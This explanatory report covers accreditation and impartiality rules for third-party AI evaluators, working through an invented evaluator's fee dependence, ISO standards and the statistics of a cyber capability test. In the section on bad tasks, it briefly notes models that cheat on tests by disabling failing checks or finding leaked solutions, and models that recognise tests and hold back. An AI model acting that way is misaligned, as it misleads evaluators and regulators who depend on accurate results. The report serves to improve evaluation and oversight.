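# Accreditation and ongoing quality inspection of third-party AI evaluators

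## What accreditation is, and who tests frontier AI models

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their AI models, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies had already promised outside checks in September, in the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the accord does not define a qualified auditor or set a test of independence. Desai (2026) pointed this out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the summary of the accord in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) supports the point, because it mentions only an independent external auditor or evaluator.

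Accreditation is a formal finding by an authoritative body that an assessor is competent and impartial for stated tasks. Older industries use it to decide who is fit to carry out checks. Laboratories that measure lead in drinking water, for example, are often accredited. Accreditation is part of a wider practice called conformity assessment, which uses testing, inspection, audit or certification to show that something meets stated requirements. Outside testing of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, has developed much faster than rules for the testers.

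### The chain of trust

Suppose a developer states that its new model cannot break into a well-defended company network. Customers and governments have little reason to take the developer's word, so an evaluator (an outside organization that tests what a model can do or how it behaves) has the model try to break into a simulated network and reports the result. Customers and governments then have to trust the evaluator, so an accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or DAkkS in Germany, examines the evaluator's staff, methods and records, asks about its ties to clients, and watches its staff carry out a real test. If the evaluator passes, the accreditation body publishes a scope of accreditation, the exact list of tests it has found the evaluator competent to perform.

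Other accreditation bodies check UKAS and DAkkS by sending assessors to examine them against ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies. This process, called peer evaluation, is the last level of international checking.

Accreditation is a judgment about the evaluator, not the model, so an accredited evaluator can properly report that a model is dangerous. It covers only the work within its scope. An evaluator accredited for network-intrusion tests has no accredited standing when it publishes on biological weapons. Another weakness is that the checks on evaluators are indirect. The evaluator tests the model, the accreditation body reviews the evaluator's procedures and a sample of its files, and the accreditation body's peers review it in the same way. Usually nobody above the evaluator repeats the test, so a wrong result can go undetected at every level.

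### Five activities and their standards

People in AI tend to use "testing", "audit" and "certification" loosely. In conformity assessment, each word has its own meaning, and the standard under which an assessor seeks accreditation depends on which of the three it does.

| Activity | What the assessor does | An AI example | Standard for the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Measures a characteristic by a set procedure | Running a model 50 times against a simulated network and counting the break-ins | ISO/IEC 17025 |
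| Inspection | Examines an item and judges whether it meets requirements, often with professional judgment | Examining a model at release to see whether the promised safeguards are switched on | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| Product certification | Attests in writing that a product meets a standard | A certificate that a customer-service agent meets a published security standard | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Management-system certification | Attests in writing that an organization's policies and procedures meet a standard | A certificate that a developer meets ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
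| Audit | Gathers evidence systematically and compares it with set criteria | Checking from records whether a developer followed its own safety policy before a release | None of its own; ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies when the audit leads to a management-system certificate |

Certifiers use audits to decide whether to issue a certificate. An AI auditor, an outside organization that checks a company's controls, claims or legal compliance, may issue no certificate and may never test a model. Customers can easily mistake a management-system certificate for a finding about a product, but a developer can deserve its certificate even when its newest model does something nobody intended. For this reason, some sellers now combine checks on a company's controls with tests of its products. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' body, and the company AIUC, in which accountants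 examine a firm's controls and AIUC-1 certification adds technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

Developers use their own terms, which don't match the table well. In August 2025 their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, sorted outside assessments into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Confirmation can mean rerunning the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring, which is testing. It can also mean reviewing whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving, or tracing the argument from test results to a claim that the model is safe. Those reviews involve no measurement, so the nearest established activity is the verification of claims, which is covered by a different standard, ISO/IEC 17029. Robustness work is also testing, but with methods the assessor chooses.

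Supplementation is the category that fits awkwardly into accreditation. Outside experts design a test for the developer or provide extra staff during a busy period, and the forum itself describes this work as less about evaluating safety claims. Most accredited fields would count it as consultancy, and an assessor who had done it would face questions before judging the same client's work. The forum did not formally match its categories to the established terms, though it planned to.

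In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute judged the science "too nascent" for evaluations to certify with confidence that a system is safe. The Frontier Model Forum found few organizations able to do rigorous, secure assessments, and no technical standards for capability evaluations, which made results from different assessors hard to compare. These are good reasons not to certify a model as safe, but weaker reasons not to accredit its tester. Laboratory accreditation depends on whether a laboratory can carry out a stated test well, which it can do without claiming that the test settles whether a model is safe. The test does need to be stable enough for someone else to examine.

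The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, has since addressed third-party evaluators in a best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026). The AI Security Institute called it the network's first such guidance and expects agreement among the institutes to make evaluations easier to compare. The guidance is advisory, with no penalty for evaluators who ignore it.

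### Who tests frontier models, who pays them and what they see

Government institutes do some of the testing. The AI Security Institute began building its team in November 2023 and tests models before and after release for misuse in chemistry, biology and hacking, for autonomous action, and for the strength of safeguards. It described a tiered pilot scheme that starts with a few days of automated tests, adds one to two weeks of manual work if the first results cause concern, and then moves to several weeks with expert attackers and sometimes human trials. The work is publicly funded, so no developer is a paying client, but the institute gets early access to models by working with the companies. The United States also has a pre-release review, under an order of June 2026. Fortune (2026) described the plan as a voluntary collaboration with the developers, and PPC Land reported that the signed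 order allows 30 days for the review, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

METR is probably the best known of the nonprofits. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Donations and a small contract from the European AI Office fund it, and the AI Security Institute is one of its supporters. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It discloses that it does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, which a developer could stop supplying after an unwelcome report.

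Other evaluators charge developers for their work. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their overseers, asks clients to pay fair market value and rules out payment that depends on results (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*). Apollo Research (2026) announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, and setting up a separate team to sell products for monitoring AI agents. FAR.AI, a research organization, also does paid consulting for developers and pledges in *We are committed to transparency* to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from this work. Some evaluators are large professional firms, such as Accenture, which Anthropic uses alongside the biosecurity group SecureBio.

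Access varies even more than money does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised something similar. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as its first embedded assessors, outside staff who work on the company's premises. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

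One of the four assessors, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, agrees with NPR. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the laboratory's terms and states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They may read the models' raw chains of thought, which are the working text a model produces before it answers, and review selected alignment tests and a large number of past transcripts. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and desk space. OpenAI approves each staff member, decides requests for further access, and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish anything about results on internal-only models.

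Transluce still keeps editorial control and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The full text goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Public readers will therefore know roughly where material is missing, but not what it said. Apollo's terms are longer but similar. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people embedded at OpenAI for four months, with limited access and the right to explain those limits in public.

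Developers and evaluators negotiated these terms between themselves. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, proposes minimum terms. Under its conditions, a frontier developer should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and the evaluator should accept no reward that depends on its findings. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should also not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

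An invented evaluator, Marlow Evaluations, shows why that last addition matters. Marlow sells capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do) to four developers and issues 12 reports a year. No developer owns any of it, it sells nothing else, and its fees don't depend on its findings, but one client supplies 60% of its fee income. Marlow meets all three of the forum's specific conditions, though the letter would also have it disclose and mitigate the conflict. If that client left, Marlow would presumably have to lay off staff, and everyone there knows this when a draft report on the client's model is circulated for comment.

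### How accreditation bodies are organized

Where Marlow would apply for accreditation depends on where it is based. Under Regulation 765/2008, each EU member state may have at most one accreditation body. That body acts with public authority, may not distribute profits, and may not compete with the assessors it accredits or with its counterparts in other member states. The national government must monitor it, in addition to the peer evaluation. A German Marlow would apply to DAkkS and normally could not apply in France instead. There is an exception for activities that the home body does not accredit, which could matter for something as new as AI capability testing. The UK has a similar arrangement, with UKAS as its sole national body.

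In the United States, by contrast, several bodies accredit laboratories, including ANAB, the International Accreditation Service, A2LA and NVLAP, a program of the federal standards agency NIST. An American evaluator like Marlow could choose any of them, which gives accreditation bodies a commercial reason to be easy to deal with.

Accreditation in one country is of limited use if authorities elsewhere ignore it, so accreditation bodies recognize one another's work through international arrangements. Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered testing, calibration and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered certification and the verification of claims. The two merged into a new body that opened on 1 January 2026 with a single Multilateral Recognition Arrangement for everything the old ones covered, according to its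 launch statement, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026). ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* describes it as the one international body now managing such arrangements. UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* reports that it has used the name Global ACI since April and brings together accreditation bodies and other stakeholders from 142 countries.

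The merger left much of the accreditation system unchanged. Existing accreditations carry over, and the old ILAC and IAF marks stay valid during the transition. Six regional groups, including the European one, still support the peer evaluations, and ISO/IEC 17011 is still the standard used. Competing American bodies can belong at the same time. The International Accreditation Service's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unites International Bodies and Builds Worldwide Trust* (2026) reports that the service was a signatory from the first day.

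Under the arrangement, regulators in Tokyo or Washington could rely on Marlow's accredited test reports from Berlin without examining the laboratory again. This would apply only to tests within Marlow's scope of accreditation, and only if its accreditation body had passed peer evaluation for that kind of work. Foreign regulators would also have to choose to rely on the arrangement, and Global ACI has asked regulators to prepare to cite it in their laws.

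## Impartiality rules for testers, inspectors and certifiers

Marlow, the invented evaluator that earns 60% of its fees from one developer, would have to answer questions about that client when it applied for accreditation, and how tough they were would depend on the standard. Testing laboratories, inspection bodies and product certifiers must all be impartial, meaning objective in practice, but the rules on their ties to the companies they assess differ. Those rules are loosest for laboratories such as Marlow.

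Laboratories still work to the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025, listed in iTeh Standards' *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories*. A new edition of ISO/IEC 17020, for inspection bodies, came out on 27 March 2026. According to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, bodies accredited to the 2012 edition have three years to move to the new one, so both are in use for now. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17065, for product certifiers, is still in force but is about to be replaced. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, put a final draft of the new edition out for public comment until 28 October.

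### Testing laboratories: ISO/IEC 17025

Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to organize its work so as to protect its impartiality, and its managers to commit to impartiality. The laboratory may not let commercial, financial or other pressure compromise its impartiality. It must keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those that come from its staff's relationships, and must be able to show how it removes or reduces each risk it finds. A note lists the usual sources of risk, including ownership, management, finances, contracts, shared resources and commissions for bringing in customers.

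The clause doesn't forbid any particular relationship, and it states that relationships don't necessarily create a risk. NIST's *Impartiality* notes that the drafters removed "independence" from the list of words that help to explain impartiality. They were writing for every kind of laboratory, including those owned by industry, according to a brochure from ISO, the standard's publisher. A steelmaker's own laboratory needs to measure the strength of steel correctly, and the steelmaker's customers want to know that it can. An accreditation body can check the laboratory's staff, equipment and methods regardless of who owns it.

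Guidance from ACCREDIA (2022), Italy's accreditation body, lists 40 situations that might threaten a laboratory's impartiality, with what the assessor should check and whether the situation is acceptable. For example, a company's in-house laboratory is acceptable if the company has assessed the risk and kept the laboratory independent of production, but not if the laboratory's manager reports to the head of production or also works in production.

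By the same reasoning, OpenAI's or Anthropic's own evaluation team could in principle gain accreditation if it did not report to the people who train the models. An accredited test report therefore shows that a competent laboratory did the test, but that laboratory may belong to the developer. Legislators who want independence from the developer have to require it separately. ACCREDIA rules out in-house laboratories for work under the EU's construction products regulation, and OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, requires the product-testing laboratories it recognizes to be independent of manufacturers.

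Assessors also have limited power to object. *Question on impartiality*, from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, addresses whether an accreditation body may declare certain relationships unacceptable in general. Under its guidance, assessors should not judge a laboratory's method of assessing risk, but should raise a finding when the laboratory has missed a risk or assessed it badly and there is proof that this affects impartiality. Such proof is hard to get. ACCREDIA's list declares some situations unacceptable without requiring proof of harm, so assessors in different countries might reach different conclusions about the same laboratory.

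### Inspection bodies: ISO/IEC 17020

An evaluator that checks a model's safeguards at release would work under the inspection standard, ISO/IEC 17020, which already applies in computing. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026) mentions that the firms that certify the cybersecurity of US defense contractors must meet it.

An inspection body's basic duties resemble a laboratory's. Under the 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, it must monitor its relationships for threats to impartiality and remove each threat or reduce it enough that it does not compromise impartiality, according to the *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) from NATA, Australia's accreditation body. It also may not pay its inspectors in a way that influences results. The standard grades independence separately. The 2012 edition had three types, A, B and C, and the new one has two, Type A and Type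 non-A. European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* calls this the main change.

A Type A body must be independent of everyone involved, which now includes purchasers and regulators. Neither the body nor its staff may design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items they inspect, or competing items, and the body may not belong to a company that does. It may share owners or directors with such a company only if those owners or directors cannot influence an inspection. It also may not have any other link that could let such a company influence the outcome, such as a contract that gives the company control of the body.

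Bodies that cannot meet these conditions can still be Type non-A. They must separate inspection from their other work, and the same person may not design or maintain an item and then inspect it unless the inspection scheme's rules allow it. A developer's own inspection team could qualify as Type non-A. One body can be Type A for some inspections and non-A for others, and a scheme's owner can require Type A.

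AI evaluators would struggle to comply with the Type A ban on using the inspected items, because they use frontier models to write code and grade transcripts. An evaluator that inspected one developer's model would breach the rule, as NATA reproduces it, if it used that model or a competitor's in its own work. Product certifiers have an exception for certified products that they need for their own operations. AI inspection would need a similar exception, or hardly any evaluator could qualify as Type A.

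### Product certifiers: ISO/IEC 17065

Under ISO (2012), a product certifier, the rest of its legal entity and any organization it controls may not design, make, install, distribute or maintain a product that the certifier certifies. They also may not offer clients consultancy, which means taking part in any of those activities.

The certifier may still explain its findings and clarify what the standard requires. For example, it can tell a developer that a customer-service agent leaked private data in 6 of 40 trials, but it cannot help design the filter that stops the leaks.

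A certifier might try to avoid the ban by moving its consultancy into a sister company outside its control. The standard permits this, but the sister company's staff may not manage the certifier, review its evaluations or take part in its decisions. The certifier's managers and decision-makers also may not work on the sister company's business.

At a certifier, people who took no part in the evaluation must review the evidence and make the certification decision. Laboratories have no equivalent duty. ACCREDIA lets the same person run a test and issue the report if the laboratory has adequate controls, such as supervision or a high degree of automation.

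Clause 5.2 requires the certifier to have a mechanism, usually a committee, that brings together parties with an interest in certification without letting any of them dominate. Its members advise on policy and on whether commercial considerations are interfering with impartial work. If top management ignores their advice, they may take the matter to the authorities or the accreditation body. ANAB explains that members have access to information on how the certifier removes or reduces its risks, and that the duty to "identify" risks means searching for them actively and continuously. For a certifier of AI products, the committee might include a developer, a hospital that buys AI tools, an insurer and a consumer group. As a laboratory, Marlow would not need such a committee.

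### A risk analysis for Marlow

Marlow would still have to analyze its risks. Suppose it has 25 staff. Three used to work for developers, and one of them, a senior engineer, still owns shares in the largest client. Last year two others gave that client unpaid advice on its internal tests. All four clients see Marlow's draft reports, have it sign nondisclosure agreements and give it free credits to run their models. The table lists what Marlow could do about each tie.

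| Risk | Safeguard | Record an assessor could inspect | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee dependence: one client pays 60% of fees | Fixed fees, payable in advance whatever the result; a target for reducing the client's share | Contracts, invoices, yearly income by client, board minutes on the target | Everyone's salary still depends on the client's renewal |
| Free model access or credits | Marlow uses credits only to test that client's model and pays list price for other use | Usage logs by project, invoices | The client can stop the supply, and Marlow could then afford fewer test runs |
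| Staff moving to and from developers | No work on a former employer's models for two years; staff who discuss a job with a developer leave its projects at once | Personnel files, project rosters, dated declarations | A tester may hope for a job offer without having any talks to declare |
| Equity | Staff sell shares in developers within 90 days of joining and do no evaluations until then | Signed yearly declarations, proof of sale | Shares in a private company may be impossible to sell on time |
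| Prior advisory work | Advisers do not evaluate the client for two years; Marlow gives no more company-specific advice | Log of advice, checked against project rosters | Colleagues may hesitate to criticize tests that Marlow helped to design |
| Developer review of drafts | Ten days for written comments on factual errors and security; Marlow decides on every change | All drafts, the client's comments, the reason for each change | Staff may soften the first draft to avoid an argument |
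| Nondisclosure terms | Marlow keeps the right to publish its findings and to describe what it had to leave out | Signed agreements, list of redactions with reasons | Readers cannot judge the importance of what is missing |
| Fear of losing access | The contract guarantees access until the test is complete; Marlow publishes refusals | Access requests, replies, connection logs | The client can decline to send its next model and give no reason |

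The two-year bars resemble a rule for management-system certifiers. According to a checklist from Hong Kong's Innovation and Technology Commission, these certifiers may not certify a client within two years of consultancy from a related body. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS* (2026) shows that certifiers of AI management systems also may not give company-specific advice. For audits of frontier developers, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction. It also recommends mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a favorable auditor.

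Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. An assessor could check this in Marlow's log of drafts. Suppose a draft reports that a model broke into the simulated network in 14 of 50 runs. The client replies that Marlow set up a tool wrongly in five of the runs, and asks for "serious risk" to be changed to "moderate risk". Marlow repeats the five runs, because that complaint is about a fact, but keeps the wording. If the log records both requests and the reasons for both answers, the assessor has fairly good evidence that the safeguard works. If the log shows no attempts to influence the conclusions, the assessor should look more closely, since the client may have made them by telephone.

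Records do less to protect impartiality when the developer controls access. Developers often invite outside evaluators voluntarily and can set the terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. After a harsh report, a developer could give the evaluator two days with the next model, or not invite it back, and need not record why.

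Models that run on the developer's own servers pose a further difficulty. ACCREDIA does not accept a testing laboratory that uses customers' equipment outside the laboratory's control, although the clause behind this rule requires only that the laboratory make sure such equipment meets the standard. If assessors followed ACCREDIA and counted the developer's servers as test equipment rather than as part of the item under test, many evaluations of unreleased models could not qualify for accreditation.

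### When losing one client would close the evaluator

Suppose Marlow has implemented and documented every safeguard in the table. It earns $6 million a year in fees, including $3.6 million from its largest client, and spends $5.4 million. Without that client, it would lose $3 million a year, and its $900,000 reserve would last less than four months. It could not replace the client or cut its costs by more than half in that time, so it would close.

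An accreditation body would probably accept Marlow anyway. ACCREDIA allows a client to bring in significant revenue if the laboratory manages the risk with a risk analysis. It even accepts a laboratory whose main client owns a significant share of it. An assessor who followed European Accreditation's answer could object only with proof that Marlow had missed or misjudged the risk and that its impartiality had suffered. Marlow has a file on the risk, and nobody has found it biasing a result.

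This outcome is arguably right. A developer's in-house laboratory can win accreditation even though all its income comes from the developer, so it would be odd to refuse Marlow because one developer supplies 60% of its income. The market is also small. If no client could supply more than 25% of fees, an evaluator with four clients would comply only if all four paid the same amount, and a new evaluator with one client could not comply at all. Large professional firms would meet such a cap easily, because any AI developer is a small part of their income, but they may know less about testing models and may want to sell the developer other services. Strict bans on hiring from developers would exclude many of the people who understand these systems best. When an evaluator declares a tie, an assessor can at least examine it.

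The argument for banning some ties is that safeguards cannot manage them. Most safeguards give a decision to someone the tie does not affect. Marlow can keep the engineer with shares off the client's project, and it can give the draft to a reviewer who never advised the client. It cannot find an unaffected person when it depends on the client's fees, because the tester, the reviewer and the director would all lose their jobs if the client left. The comparison with an in-house laboratory is also weaker than it looks, because readers can discount a report they know comes from the developer's own staff, but Marlow's clients pay for an outsider's opinion.

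Pressure of this kind might also leave no evidence for an assessor to find. Much of a capability evaluation depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools and effort that bring out a model's full ability. Suppose the client's model has broken into the network in 4 of 50 runs after a week's work, and another week of better prompting would raise that to 20. The team leader decides that a week is enough. The report describes its runs accurately, the log of drafts shows nothing improper, and nobody at the client has asked for anything. Evidence from other industries suggests that payment by the client biases results.

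The standards already ban some ties without requiring proof of harm. Certifiers may not advise on what they certify, and Type A inspectors may not own or make what they inspect. None of the three standards limits income from one client, but the last Type A provision comes close because it covers any link through which a company that makes the inspected items could influence the outcome. On a strict reading, a developer has such a link if Marlow would have to close without its business, but on a looser reading the provision concerns control, which a client does not gain just by paying a fee.

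The case for a ban is stronger when everyone's job is under threat, because none of Marlow's safeguards deals with that. Managing the risk is probably enough for shares, drafts and former employers. ISO/IEC 17025 does not give an accreditation body a clear basis for refusing to accredit Marlow, so a regulator or the owner of a testing scheme would have to add the ban. California, for example, has its own independence criteria for AI auditors.

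Requiring an evaluator to be able to work for a year without any one client might be more practical than a percentage cap. Marlow would then need a reserve of $3 million. It is $2.1 million short, which would take three and a half years to save from its annual surplus of $600,000. A donor could close the gap sooner, and so might a different way of paying evaluators, which Brundage and colleagues want explored urgently. Even with a full reserve, Marlow would still have a reason to please its largest client, but it would have a year to find other work if that client left.

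## Laboratory accreditation applied to an AI capability test

Marlow could satisfy every impartiality rule and still be bad at testing. Most of ISO/IEC 17025 is about technical competence, and one test can show what it would require of an AI evaluator. Marlow has a suite of 200 cyber tasks. Each task gives a model a fixed budget and a small computer system with a weakness, and the model passes if it retrieves a secret string. A client's new model passes 80 of the 200 tasks, or 40%. The client wants the report to state whether the model is below a danger limit of 50%.

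Real tests are about this size. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that OpenAI's model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges (38%), while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

### Staff, equipment and software

A laboratory must decide what education, training and skill each role needs, keep evidence that its staff have them, and authorize named people for particular jobs, such as changing a method or signing a report. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), commenting on a testing standard that NIST was planning, wanted experts with academic training and practical experience to take part in evaluations of biological, chemical and cyber threats. That is sensible for the people who write Marlow's tasks, but a degree is poor evidence of skill at elicitation, which is newer. Marlow could have each new tester work on an older model that experienced colleagues have already tested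 thoroughly. If the new tester gets a score of 20% from a model that scored 45% when colleagues tested it, the tester is not ready to work alone.

The standard counts software and reference data as equipment, so Marlow's equipment includes the simulated systems, the grading program and the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools). Marlow must check that each item works before using it, record its version and prevent unintended changes. These steps are difficult when the item belongs to someone else. If Marlow rents a model to help grade transcripts, for example, the provider could change it overnight.

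The AI Security Institute has had a problem with its own test equipment. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. It also discloses that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login credentials but effectively started as attackers with a foothold, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The error occurred even though the team was well resourced. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

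A design review can easily miss a mistake in the build. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to verify equipment before putting it into service. Marlow could do this with a script that takes minutes to run and tries, from the model's starting position, to reach every machine that should be off limits to the model.

### What the score is meant to show

Method validation means showing that a test method measures what it is meant to measure, well enough for its intended use. A laboratory that writes its own method, as Marlow did, has to validate it, while one that follows a published standard method only has to show that it can perform the method properly.

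Two recent guides help with this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft AI 800-2 in January 2026, with comments open until the end of March. The draft covers choosing and running a benchmark, then analyzing and reporting the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished in July, builds on that draft and adds advice, especially on elicitation. Both guides are voluntary. The network's guide also does not cover tests that evaluators build themselves, the interpretation of results, or agentic tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Marlow's suite is agentic and built in-house, so much of the advice applies to it only by analogy. The network plans to focus particularly on agentic capabilities next, according to the AI Security Institute's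 *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Both guides start with the purpose of the test, and Marlow's 40% score could serve several purposes. It could mean that the model solves 40% of these tasks, that it would solve about 40% of similar tasks, or that it could break into real companies. The first claim needs little more than correct grading. Governments care most about the third, which 200 small exercises cannot establish.

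Zero Energy was an attempt to get closer to that last claim. Engineers had planted a weak route for models to find in the AI Security Institute's earlier networks, but they planted none in this one. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching it, so the result does not show whether the models could avoid detection. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on this network, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate there as low as 74%. More runs on the same network would not show how the model does on a different one.

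To support a broader claim, Marlow could run several models on both its suite and a full simulated network. If the models that pass the most tasks also get furthest into the network, the tasks probably measure something useful. The AI Security Institute made a similar comparison in another exercise, running seven models on an existing simulated network and a new one, for 122 runs in total.

The purpose also determines how to count a pass. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft from Princeton, argues that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. That is clearly right for a customer-service agent, but an unreliable model can still be dangerous for hacking because the attacker can try again. A model that solves a task in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

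### Bad tasks, leaked answers and models that notice the test

Even when a test has a clear purpose, its scores can be wrong because the tasks are faulty. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, each already reviewed by three experts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each of these problems, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the automatic tests rejected correct solutions for lacking a detail that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

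The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited. The audit found about 82 bad problems, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500. The best models were already scoring 80.9%, so bad tests could have accounted for most of the remaining 19.1%. OpenAI chose problems that a model had struggled with, so its audit was good at finding tests that were too strict but poor at finding tests that let wrong answers through. Marlow should check a random sample of its 80 passes as well as its 120 failures. Some passes may be the result of cheating. The international network warns of models that look up answers online, disable a failing check or find solution files left in the test environment.

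Leaked answers inflate scores. SWE-bench problems come from public code that AI developers also use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Google's model needed only a problem's ID. Leaked answers can also help a model pass tests that require details missing from the problem description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning showed that it remembered such a detail from the published software.

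The obvious remedy is to test models on data they have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has started a program to do this, beginning with models that handle images as well as text. Marlow can avoid publishing its tasks, but it has to give them to every model it tests, often on the developer's own servers, so after a year with four clients the tasks may not be very private.

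A model may also recognize that it is being tested and act differently, for example by holding back on dangerous tasks. The network's document tells evaluators to report any sign of this in the model's output, but cautions that a model can be aware of the test without mentioning it. There is no established way to measure such unstated awareness. Marlow could rewrite 40 tasks to look like ordinary system administration and compare the pass rates on the two versions. A large gap would be informative, but finding no gap would be only weak reassurance, because the model might recognize both versions as tests.

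Weak elicitation is harder to deal with, partly because the usual precaution, tuning prompts on separate tasks, leaves fewer tasks for scoring. Testers who adjust their prompts on the same tasks they later score can end up fitting the prompts to those tasks. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using a handful of tasks for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. If Marlow split its 200 tasks this way, about 50 would be left for scoring, and the 95% interval around a 40% result would run from 26% to 54%. Marlow would do better to write extra tasks for tuning and keep all 200 for the score.

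### From a pass rate to a verdict

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a testing laboratory to evaluate its measurement uncertainty, the range within which the true value plausibly lies given all known sources of error. For Marlow's score the simplest calculation treats the tasks as independent draws from a large pool of similar tasks. With a pass rate p of 0.4 and n = 200 tasks, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.4 × 0.6/200) ≈ 0.035,

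or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from roughly 33% to 47%.

Cyber tasks are seldom independent, though. Suppose Marlow's engineers built 20 families of ten tasks, each around one kind of weakness. A model that understands the weakness tends to pass most of the family, and one that doesn't tends to fail most of it. If the correlation ρ between tasks in the same family is 0.3 and each family has m = 10 tasks, the variance grows by a factor of

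1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7.

The standard error grows by the square root of that factor, to about 6.7 points, and the interval widens to roughly 27% to 53%. The 200 tasks carry about as much information as 54 independent ones. Running every task five more times would reduce the random variation from individual runs but add no new families. Marlow would gain more by writing 100 pairs of related tasks, which would narrow the interval to about 32% to 48% at the same correlation.

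If a claim covers only these 200 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and the interval only has to cover variation between runs. Evaluators often don't make clear which claim they are making. A second NIST document, AI 800-3, uses a statistical technique called generalized linear mixed models, which can separate the difficulty of the tasks from the ability of the model. NIST tried it on 22 models and three benchmarks and found that in many cases it estimated uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

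The client still wants a verdict. To give one, Marlow needs a decision rule, fixed in advance, that specifies how to account for uncertainty when comparing the score with the limit. The table shows the results of applying three possible rules to the same 80 passes.

| Marlow reports "below the 50% limit" if ... | Independent tasks (33% to 47%) | Families of ten (27% to 53%) |
|---|---|---|
| the score is below 50% | Below the limit | Below the limit |
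| the whole interval is below 50% | Below the limit | No verdict |
| any part of the interval is below 50% | Below the limit | Below the limit |

The last rule is very generous. With tasks in families, a model that scored 55% would have an interval of about 42% to 68%, so Marlow would report it as below the limit. Under the strict middle rule, a model could pass at most 74 tasks, compared with 86 if the tasks were independent. Marlow could clear this model at a lower confidence level, if it accepted a risk of about 10%, instead of 2.5%, of clearing a model that is really at the limit.

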